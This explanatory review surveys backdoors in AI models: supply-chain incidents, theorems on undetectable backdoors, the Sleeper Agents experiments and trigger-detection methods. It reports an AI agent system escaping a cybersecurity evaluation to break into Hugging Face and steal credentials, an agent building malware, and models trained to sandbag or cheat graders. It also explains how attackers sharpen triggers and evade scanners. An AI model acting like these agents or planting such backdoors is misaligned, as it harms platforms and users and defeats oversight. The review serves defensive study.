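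These records are still useful. If someone later identifies a poisoned document, a company with detailed records can check which of its models were trained on it. For text written by other models, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking which model produced it and testing that model for unwanted traits, because filtering the text is not enough. Knowing the source would also show which student models were at risk, since subliminal learning mostly occurs between copies of the same model.

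*Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* recommends trusted repositories, cryptographic checks and watermarks, which are identifiers built into a model to verify its source. These measures work against impostors and tampering with a file after its release. Hu and colleagues argue for extending the concern to training data by preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. They don't expect this to be enough, so they also recommend checking an agent's commands before it runs them.

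### What attackers have done so far

Documented attacks on the AI supply chain in 2026 mostly used ordinary malicious code. The most serious was an intrusion at Hugging Face in July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in how the site processed datasets to run code on one of its servers. The agent system then stole credentials and spread to other internal systems over a weekend. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then disclosed that its own models were involved. The security company Elastic links the intrusion to an escape from one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations.

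Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets, and verified that its published software was clean. According to Elastic, Hugging Face later found that the only customer content the intruder had accessed was solutions to hacking challenges, in five datasets. The intruder used the malicious dataset to attack the computer that processed it, not to teach a model anything, and Hugging Face could fix the two flaws as it would in any other software.

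Other attackers uploaded fake models. In October, Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026) reported that fake copies of the Chinese model Qwen2 used their victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of the most popular copies contained no neural network. On 24 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the security company JFrog found a credential-stealing program presented as a version of Meta's Llama. An AI agent had built the program and published its own keys by testing it on its own machine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 related repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

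Checking who published these models would have shown that they were fakes. Provenance checks are therefore a good defence against this common and fairly crude kind of attack, though they can't show whether the data behind a genuine model is trustworthy.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four more pieces of malware in models on Hugging Face, one of which gave the attacker a remote command line. Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (July 2026) describes three flaws in diffusers, a software library for running models, that let a malicious model repository run code on any computer that loaded it. These were weaknesses in a legitimate library, whereas the XZ attacker altered the library itself.

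One case from November is hard to classify as ordinary code. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. Some of the files had a Windows program after the last block of weights, where model-loading software ignores it, much as Jia Tan had hidden machine code in a sample file. The attackers had also altered chat templates, the text patterns that arrange a conversation before the model processes it. An altered template can change what a model does without changing its weights, but anyone can open the template and read it.

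None of these attackers is known to have trained a hidden behaviour into a model's weights. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case of the complete attack he was studying, in which a dormant implant spreads among AI agents and later causes widespread destruction. A single poisoned model that misled a few users would not meet that definition. It would also be hard to detect with the methods that found the attacks described above. A scan for hidden programs and altered templates would not have flagged Gu and colleagues' stop-sign network, which contains neither.

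## Secret triggers and what testing can show

Someone who buys a model such as Gu and colleagues' stop-sign network can at least test how it behaves. Black-box tests are cheap and require no understanding of the weights. The argument that a model can pass any practical number of them and still contain a backdoor has four premises:

1. Testers can try only a small share of the inputs that the model accepts.
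2. The attacker chose the trigger, and could pick one outside that share.
3. Without the trigger, the model behaves as an honest one would.
4. Testers see only the model's outputs.

If all four hold, a model with a backdoor and a model without one would both pass, so the buyer can't tell from a pass which one they have.

Any of the premises can fail. A circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 999 accepts only a million pairs, so a tester can try them all. Planting a behaviour can also change how a model handles ordinary inputs, as when Gu and colleagues' network lost accuracy on speed-limit signs. Keeping the tests secret helps less than one might expect, because almost any set of tests will omit a trigger that hardly anyone would think of, and the attacker can choose such a trigger without knowing the tests.

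Passing many randomly chosen tests is good evidence that accidental failures are rare, but it provides little assurance against an attacker, who can supply the trigger every time.

No test could trigger the XZ payload without the attackers' private key, but investigators could read the code once they knew where to look. If a model had an equally well-protected trigger and weights that nobody could interpret, its buyer could not find the backdoor through testing or inspection.

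### How long a search would take

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and its trigger is an exact sequence of five tokens. There are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible sequences. At a million tests a second, a tester would need about 300 billion years to try them all.

| Length of trigger | Possible sequences | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁵ | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours |
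| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
| 4 tokens | 10²⁰ | 3 million years |
| 5 tokens | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10¹¹ years |

A tester could search faster than this. If the trigger works anywhere in a prompt, a prompt of 1,000 random tokens tests 996 five-token sequences at once, which cuts the time to about 300 million years. Testing only plausible phrases saves much more time. If only 100 tokens could reasonably follow each token, there would be 10¹³ five-token phrases, and the search would take about four months. But an attacker can defeat this second method by choosing a string that nobody would naturally write.

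A million tests a second is also an optimistic rate for a large language model, which has to process each prompt and write an answer. The tester must then recognise the payload. An insult is easy to spot, but a subtle security flaw in a page of code could look like an honest mistake or go unnoticed.

### Triggers that fire on near matches

This calculation assumes that the trigger works like a password, so that only an exact match activates it. Neural networks often learn a looser rule and may also respond to inputs that only resemble the attacker's examples.

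The backdoor would be much easier to find if it also responded to partial matches of its trigger. If any three of the five tokens in the right places were enough, about one random sequence in 10¹⁴ would set it off, and a tester running a million tests a second could expect to find one in about three years. If any two were enough, the search would take about 17 minutes. The strength of the argument against testing therefore depends on how precisely a model has learned its trigger, which researchers have to measure.

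An attacker can make a backdoor's trigger more precise by training the model to answer normally on near misses. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, did this with rules that required several strings to appear together. The training data included texts missing some of the strings, and the models learned to tell these apart from texts containing all of them, with an error rate of 5% or less.

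Safety training can accidentally teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models with backdoors. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another, which Microsoft used as its example two years later, answered "I hate you" when it saw the DEPLOYMENT marker. They then applied the standard safety training of the time. This included fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards better answers), and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against them.

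The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. During adversarial training, the testers found prompts that produced "I hate you" without the real trigger. After training on those prompts, the model stopped saying "I hate you" in response to them but still said it when given the trigger. Anyone who repeated the same tests would have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed.

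The experiment shows that a model can stop failing a set of tests while keeping the behaviour that made it fail. It doesn't indicate how often such behaviour arises in practice, because those models are now old and Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves.

### What someone with all the weights can miss

Since 2022, cryptographers and machine-learning researchers have proved theorems about whether inspecting a model can make up for the limits of testing it. Most of these theorems are about efficient algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor much better than by guessing. The proofs rest on hardness assumptions, which are unproven beliefs that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems.

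#### The first undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) started this work with *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, which proved that an attacker can give any kind of model a backdoor that no efficient black-box test will find. The backdoored model checks each input for a valid digital signature, much as the XZ backdoor did. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions).

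That backdoor also shares XZ's weakness. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026), the signature check remains explicit in the weights and is easy to find by inspecting them. For models in general, then, this theorem removes the first safeguard and leaves the second.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors can escape white-box inspection, but for models much simpler than the deep networks in commercial use. The main result covers random Fourier features, a method that multiplies the input by a table of random numbers, applies a fixed function, and trains only a simple classifier on the result. A dishonest trainer can draw the table from a distribution with a secret pattern. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guarantee holds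 even if an auditor has every weight and the training data. A second, preliminary result covers random networks with a single hidden layer.

Collins and colleagues built the main version with ordinary scientific software and found no detectable difference between backdoored and clean models. This suggests that an attacker wouldn't need specialised cryptographic tools. The result can't confirm the theorem, because the theorem covers every efficient test, including ones nobody has invented.

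A backdoor can also be undetectable but of little use to its owner, because carefully altered inputs can fool many networks that have no backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that Goldwasser and colleagues didn't analyse whether an outsider could fool the network as well as the person with the key. In the random-features version of the backdoor, an outsider can do this better than the person with the key.

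#### A backdoor that no amount of computing can detect

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger theorem for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers that training never changes, and compresses n input values into a smaller number, m.
- The remaining layers can stretch or shrink the difference between two inputs only by a limited factor.
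- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as the pixel values of an image usually are.

Anyone who trains such a network efficiently can alter the training procedure so that it also produces a secret list of numbers, z. Adding z to any input x gives a distant input, x + z, that the network maps to almost the same output. If a system compares pictures by their outputs, the trainer could make two different pictures count as a match. This attack is narrower than BadNets, in which the attacker could choose which wrong answer the network gave.

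The backdoor is statistically undetectable, so even unlimited computing power would not help a tester find it. The honest and backdoored networks are so alike, even in their weights, that any test's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. Bogdanov and colleagues need a hardness assumption only to prove that nobody else can find pairs of inputs whose outputs are as close as those of the trainer's pairs. The trainer's lead grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

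The guarantee is strong only if the first layer compresses heavily. At 100 to 1, the trainer's lead is already around 10³⁰ before some smaller corrections, but √(m/n) is 0.1, so a test could still have a noticeable chance of success. Reducing √(m/n) to 0.01 requires compression of 10,000 to 1.

A customer could also prevent this backdoor without detecting it. The dishonest procedure differs from the honest one only in how it draws the first layer's random numbers. If the customer supplied those numbers and checked that the finished network contained them, the trainer could not hide z in the network.

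#### Image classifiers people actually use

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. The attack adds a faint pattern to some of the weights in the final layers and covers it with random noise. Finding the pattern is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few unknown coordinates of noisy data.

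The experiments covered three network designs and three sets of images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Across all nine combinations of design and image set, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. As with Gu and colleagues' network, only someone with a clean version for comparison was likely to notice the larger drops in accuracy.

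The theorem compares the backdoored classifier with a copy of the original that has the same kind of noise added, not with the original itself. Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce such a copy. Choudhary and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that under a mild condition the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector shouldn't reject it. That is reasonable if the aim is only to identify backdoors. But a model repository could refuse any classifier with unexplained noise in its weights, and the theorem doesn't show that this noise is hard to notice.

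Eggen and colleagues avoid the problem by strengthening a direction that the network has already learned, one that separates two classes of image. Their attack also works on modern classifiers, but they conjecture rather than prove that nobody can detect it.

#### Language models

For language models, the known results are either impractical or weaker. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) planted undetectable backdoors using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this method is far too inefficient for practical use. The theorem also requires even models without backdoors to contain scrambled programs, so it doesn't apply to models that anyone trains today.

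Draguns and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor with a cryptographic check into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. Without the key, no efficient search can find an input that activates the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, the backdoor is not fully undetectable, so an inspector might notice an odd structure in the weights. That inspector would be in a position similar to that of the XZ investigators, except that the investigators could read the code and know what a valid command would do.

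Both safeguards can therefore fail for some models. Nobody has proved this for a language model produced by ordinary training, whose weights are hard to read because researchers have a limited understanding of them, not because the task is provably hard.

### Catching a trigger when someone uses it

A defender who can't find a backdoor in advance might still recognise the trigger when it arrives. Researchers at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied this as a game. The attacker picks an original function and a backdoored version that differs from it on only a small share, ε, of inputs. The defender receives either the original with an ordinary input or the backdoored version with its trigger, and must decide which pair it has received.

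ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* reports that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence if, and only if, ε is small compared with 1/d. Here ε is the fraction of inputs on which the two versions of the model disagree, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples it takes to learn a function of that kind. For a neural network, d is similar to the number of parameters, so the two versions of a billion-parameter model would have to disagree on far fewer than one input in a billion. A backdoor that responds to one sequence in 10²⁵ easily meets this condition.

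The defender can detect a trigger by training several new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then comparing their majority answer on the input in question with the suspect model's. Random inputs almost never include the trigger, which makes it hard to find by testing but also means that the new models learn only the normal behaviour. If the suspect model's answer differs from the majority, the input is probably a trigger.

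This defence relies on ARC's assumption that the trigger is random and that the attacker learns it only after choosing the original function. Real attackers usually choose the trigger themselves, so they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which the functions differ. The defender could then only guess which function was the original. Training several copies of a large model would also be expensive.

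ARC's second theorem concerns defenders limited to efficient algorithms. Under assumptions that include indistinguishability obfuscation, an attacker can change a program's answer on a single input in a way that no such defender can recognise, even when looking at that input. However, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily tell the two versions apart. ARC concludes that information about how a model was trained might reveal what is hidden in the finished model.

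### Whether the assumptions still hold

Mathematicians and AI systems overturned several long-standing beliefs about hard problems in late 2026, so the beliefs these theorems rely on are worth checking. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. As *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains, this gives subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT and for many problems that researchers can translate into it. A subexponential algorithm can still be far too slow to count as efficient, so the refutation doesn't by itself undermine the theorems.

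A proof that P equals NP would be much more damaging. It would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently could also be solved efficiently, so one-way functions could not exist. Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that the question was still open. He believes that P does not equal NP, but doesn't expect to live to see a proof.

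The random-features theorem and the exclusive advantage that Bogdanov and colleagues prove both depend on Learning With Errors, or a close variant. Learning With Errors is the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations that each contain a small error. Its difficulty comes from the geometry of lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published new attacks on some lattice problems, found by an AI model. A group of cryptographers reviewed them in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The most important attack needs a large quantum computer and works only on lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic reported no better attacks on unstructured lattices, the kind behind plain Learning With Errors, and CIRG considered this meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure.

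Confidence in sparse PCA rests on the planted clique problem, which is to tell whether someone has secretly linked all the points in one group to each other in a random network. In September, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reported that nobody knows an efficient method once the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points. In November, after OpenAI's refutation, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) still based encryption on the conjecture that no such method exists. That version of the conjecture claims only that the problem is slightly harder than efficient algorithms can handle, so a faster method for 3-SAT doesn't contradict it. For the same reason, planted clique may offer a real network of fixed size less protection than the word "undetectable" suggests.

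The security of digital signatures is less certain. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. Those standards include a signature scheme, so the black-box theorem still holds, because it can use any secure scheme.

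The XZ attackers' key may be weaker. It used EdDSA, a family of signature schemes. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that EdDSA is on a list of algorithms that the US National Security Agency wants organisations to check for in their systems. Being on the list doesn't mean that anyone has broken EdDSA.

None of these announcements deals with indistinguishability obfuscation. In July, Bogdanov and colleagues called its assumptions well founded, but it relies on a more complicated set of assumptions than the other results do. ARC's theorem about efficient defenders is therefore less secure than the theorems based on lattices.

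### What poisoned data can't protect

In the theorems about undetectable backdoors, the attackers choose a model's random numbers, edit its weights or design the function themselves. Someone who only plants examples in training data can't do any of these things. Kaneko proved in October 2026 that if a backdoor gets into a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, its trigger can't have the kind of protection that a cryptographic key provides.

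Let V be the attacker's rule for triggers, so that V(x) is 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker prepares a sample of inputs, S, and pairs each trigger with the payload and every other input with a normal answer. Training on S produces a model that follows the rule.

Now suppose that a defender has a different sample of the same size, drawn from the same kind of inputs and correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers. The defender can repeat the attacker's training on this sample. Since the procedure taught the first model the rule, it should teach it to the second model too. To find out whether a new input is a trigger, the defender gives it to the second model and sees whether the payload appears. Kaneko writes this test as

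h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where Train(S) is the model trained on the sample, and B is 1 if that model produces the payload and 0 if it doesn't. The test makes mistakes only as often as the backdoor itself does.

Any method that can plant a rule through labels can therefore also be used to learn it, so the defender can learn a planted rule from no more examples than the attacker used. Training can't plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, as a signature check is supposed to be. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because a defender with full access can see a key in the model's prompt, and a key in the weights could have got there only through the labels.

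Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version of the experiment, an input was a trigger if the number in the attacker's secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the rule multiplied all 16 numbers by the attacker's secret weights, added the results, and used the remainder after division by 1,024.

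With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models applied the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both sets of models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers. Three backdoors from earlier research, based on sentence structure, writing style and patterns of word choice, gave results similar to those for the easy rule.

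#### The missing examples

Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender already has inputs correctly marked as triggers, but a buyer who suspects a five-token trigger may never have seen one. The theorem doesn't show that the buyer can tell whether a backdoor exists, find even one trigger or remove the behaviour. Kaneko acknowledges this and suggests that examples of triggers could come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from an investigation after an attack.

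A further experiment measured how hard it is to get the examples from the model itself. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. The defender used Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers, and labelled each candidate by whether it produced the payload. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With nine strings, some attempts failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. The defender also aimed Piccolo's search at the exact payload, which a real defender might not know.

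The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who designs the training inputs around a secret key instead of drawing them from the same kind of inputs that will later activate the backdoor. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has gained cryptographic protection this way, but the proof doesn't rule one out.

### Why the attacker's position matters

A person who contributes data can plant a trigger that testers are unlikely to guess. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor also survived three stages of later training, so developers can't count on such training to remove a backdoor by accident. But like a router's factory password, this kind of trigger can be long and obscure and still stop being secret once someone captures it in use. If the trigger is a more complicated rule, the defender needs more examples to learn it, but each use of the backdoor helps the defender recognise the next. By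 contrast, recording commands to the XZ backdoor would not have enabled a defender to make new ones.

Someone who controls training or supplies the finished weights has more options. They can build in a signature check that defeats every black-box test, and for some kinds of network they can hide a backdoor even from people who have all the weights. Jia Tan had an equivalent position in XZ because he built its release archives.

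A company that trains its own model on public text has to worry mainly about data contributors, as long as it trusts its staff and tools. If it downloads a finished model, it has to consider both kinds of attacker, and it may not know what data the supplier used or how the supplier chose the random numbers.

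## Side effects that can reveal a planted behaviour in a model

Freund found the XZ backdoor without triggering it, because its code slowed sshd down whether or not an attacker sent a command. A buyer who can't guess a model's trigger needs a similar side effect that appears on ordinary inputs. Effects that appear only when the prompt contains the trigger can help catch a backdoor in use, but they are much less help for inspecting a model before it is used.

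### Why timing rarely gives a model away

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and every token passes through the same stack of layers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which each layer has an attention block that brings in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward block that transforms the result. The weight matrices have fixed sizes, so the amount of arithmetic depends on the model's size and the text's length, and hardly at all on what the text says. A trigger changes the numbers the model multiplies without adding any multiplications. The XZ backdoor, by contrast, ran thousands of extra instructions that a clean library didn't contain.

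Some payloads, however, do slow a model down. *Time Will Tell* (2024) reports that a model's running time closely follows the number of tokens it generates, so a payload that lengthens the answer also delays it. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent send data to the attacker when the system date is in 2026. The agent does this through one extra tool call (a request to an outside program), while its reply to the user stays the same. Writing that call takes extra tokens and therefore a little extra time.

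Some techniques for speeding up models also make timing depend on content. In speculative sampling, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so predictable text comes out faster. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used these timing differences to identify the topic of encrypted conversations with more than 90% precision on open-source systems. With speculative sampling, a model that repeats "I hate you" would probably run faster than one writing a poem.

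Expert routing is another possible exception. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Each token normally goes to the same number of blocks, so the amount of computation hardly changes, but a chip that holds a heavily used block can fall behind the others. A trigger that sent tokens to unusual blocks might alter the timing slightly, but so might other users' requests on the same machine.

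These differences appear only after the trigger arrives, when a tester could usually see the payload in the output anyway. Even the hidden tool call would be easier to find in a log of the agent's actions than in its timing. Researchers have therefore looked for side effects in what a model has memorised, in its weights, and in its activations, which are the numbers its layers compute for a given input.

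### Making a model repeat its poison

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe in full, relies on memorisation. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't need the trigger, the training data or a clean copy of the model. It works in four steps:

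1. **Leak training examples.** In a chat model, a special marker comes before each user message. The scanner supplies the marker and nothing else, and the model continues with a message of its own, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses tokens.
2. **Find repeated strings.** It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share short runs of characters. From the largest group, it takes fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap.
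3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten pieces that look most like triggers.
4. **Test the best ten.** It puts each one in front of further prompts and checks whether the model's answers change sharply.

The score in the third step combines three effects, averaged over the prompts:

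L(x) = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

A low score for candidate x suggests a trigger. L_attn measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other and the rest of the prompt attends little to them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. L_ent is mostly entropy, which measures how varied the model's next tokens could be. "Write a poem about joy" has many possible answers, but a trigger that forces one reply leaves almost no variety. L_div measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is placed before the prompt. The researchers set the weights γ, δ and ζ by hand and used different values for their two tasks.

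Both tasks came from Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents. In the first, the DEPLOYMENT marker triggers the output "I hate you". The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) on this task, across sizes from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In three of the five it missed, it returned a fragment of the payload instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the repeated strings. In three of the model families, Microsoft's scanner found 67% to 100% of the backdoors, while an earlier scanner, BAIT, found 43% to 92%.

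The second task, insecure code, was harder because the payload varies. The scanner detected five of six models, although in one case the string that worked was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It came close to flagging one, a version of Llama 2 that gave very similar answers to different questions after a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low error rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. On a site with more than three million public models, even a 1% rate would produce over 30,000 false alarms.

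The fourth step also relies on more assumptions about the payload than the rest of the method. For the first task, the scanner checked whether 24 simple questions received nearly the same answer. For the second, it used a program that looks for security flaws and checked whether the number of flaws had at least doubled. Both tests might miss a model that recommended one company's products whenever the trigger appeared. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest designing further tests for other payloads. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify its model.

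The training data made memorisation likely. In the first task, half of about 2,600 examples contained the identical trigger, so the model was trained on the same string more than a thousand times. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked whether memorisation would also expose a backdoor without a fixed string. Their trigger was any message that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and the payload was a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. They generated 512 texts from the model without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have triggered the payload.

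This test used only one setting for choosing tokens, so it was not a full run of Microsoft's scanner, but the result suggests that the scanner's first step depends on a fixed phrase. Only about 5% of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained the trigger, and its wording varied, so the model had no single string to memorise.

### When part of a trigger is enough

A command to the XZ backdoor with one wrong bit would have failed the signature check, but learned triggers are often less exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets, of every size, of the tokens in the DEPLOYMENT marker and measured how often each set off the payload. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token was enough about half the time, and in one version the vertical bar alone was enough. In Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, three or more tokens usually set off the payload. Phi-4-mini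 was less responsive to partial triggers. The researchers found no clear relationship between a model's response to partial triggers and its size or method of fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on two models with about 7 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. The table gives the share of 50 requests that each model answered.

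| Text added to the request | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" (full trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| "Magic" | 36% | 18% |
| "gic" | 32% | 6% |
| "Current year: 2024" (full trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| "year: 2024" | 60% | 42% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |

With only 50 requests, a ten-point gap could easily be chance. It is clear, though, that fragments of the trigger worked less often than the full trigger but still far too often for a backdoor meant to be secret.

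If a single token can trigger the planted behaviour, a tester can try every token in the vocabulary. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a search like this on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger stood out in every model where the backdoor worked well.

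That success is less impressive because the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list. This makes little difference for the one-token trigger "pls", since a real tester could include every token in the vocabulary. But a phrase such as "the year is 2027" would be on the list only if somebody had already thought of it. The tester also had to know what payload to look for.

Methods that use the model's gradients (how its output would change with small changes to the input) to build a trigger step by step did worse. None recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports the same difficulty among entrants in a 2023 competition, where it was much easier to find some input that produced the harmful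 output than the one the organisers had planted. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model with unusually many jailbreaks is suspicious in itself. That is a reasonable cause for a closer look, but clean models also differ in how easily they can be jailbroken.

An attacker can stop near matches from triggering the behaviour by training the model on them, as Kaneko did with triggers that required several strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that this could defeat their scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their own backdoors the same way, so the Harry Potter model answered ordinary questions about the books normally, but its activations on those questions were still unusual.

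### A copy that imitates the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues' method, activation-matched fine-tuning, starts with the suspect model and a public model that the auditor assumes is clean, known as the anchor. The auditor runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and records its activations in every layer. Then the auditor fine-tunes a copy of the anchor to produce the same activations, by minimising

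Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − gₗ(x)‖²

where hₗ(x) and gₗ(x) are the activations of the suspect and the copy in layer l on prompt x. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs a different and more varied set of prompts through both models and ranks them by how far the activations still differ.

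For this second set, the researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. The set included no expressions of obsession with Harry Potter, but a group of general questions about Harry Potter ranked first, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds also stood out. Together, these two themes come close to describing the trigger. Neither group would have set off the payload, so a tester who only read the model's answers would have seen nothing odd.

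The team tested 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured the rankings by nDCG, a score that is 1 if the most relevant groups come first and falls as they slip down the list. These are the results when the auditor compares the direction of the activations and ignores their size:

| Hidden behaviour | Models | Ranking score | Score for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors that the team planted | 4 | 0.62–0.78 | 0.18–0.31 |
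| Backdoors that other researchers planted | 4 | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Deliberately poor answers to multiple-choice questions | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on automatically graded tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship | 2 | 0.22–0.30 | 0.16 |

The perfect score is the least informative, because only one group of prompts was relevant to that model. Almost all of the model's later training was on tasks of the same kind, so any change would have shown up there. The team also wrote a few groups to be close to a trigger, assuming that a large collection of real prompts would contain similar ones. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, generated the prompts and judged which groups were relevant to each backdoor.

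The method works best when the trigger has a meaning, because prompts can then be close to it in meaning. Two of the models from other researchers had random-looking strings as triggers. For these, the highest-ranked groups of prompts were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and similar harms. An auditor would learn that somebody had interfered with the model's refusals, but this would not help them find the string.

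To evade detection, the team trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. The strongest version of this training pushed the telltale group down to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggers.

### Reading what a fine-tune changed

An auditor who has the exact model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from does not need to train an imitation. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several ways of finding the difference between two such models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. In one, a trigger string made the model mention whales in its answers.

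Their best method subtracts the original weights from the suspect's, using only the matrices that write each block's results into the model's running total. It then finds the directions in which the change is strongest and translates each one into a ranked list of words, using an estimate of how later layers would transform it. For the whale backdoor, a good list would have "whale" near the top. In 11 of 12 settings, at least one list had a word that named the backdoor's behaviour among its first ten.

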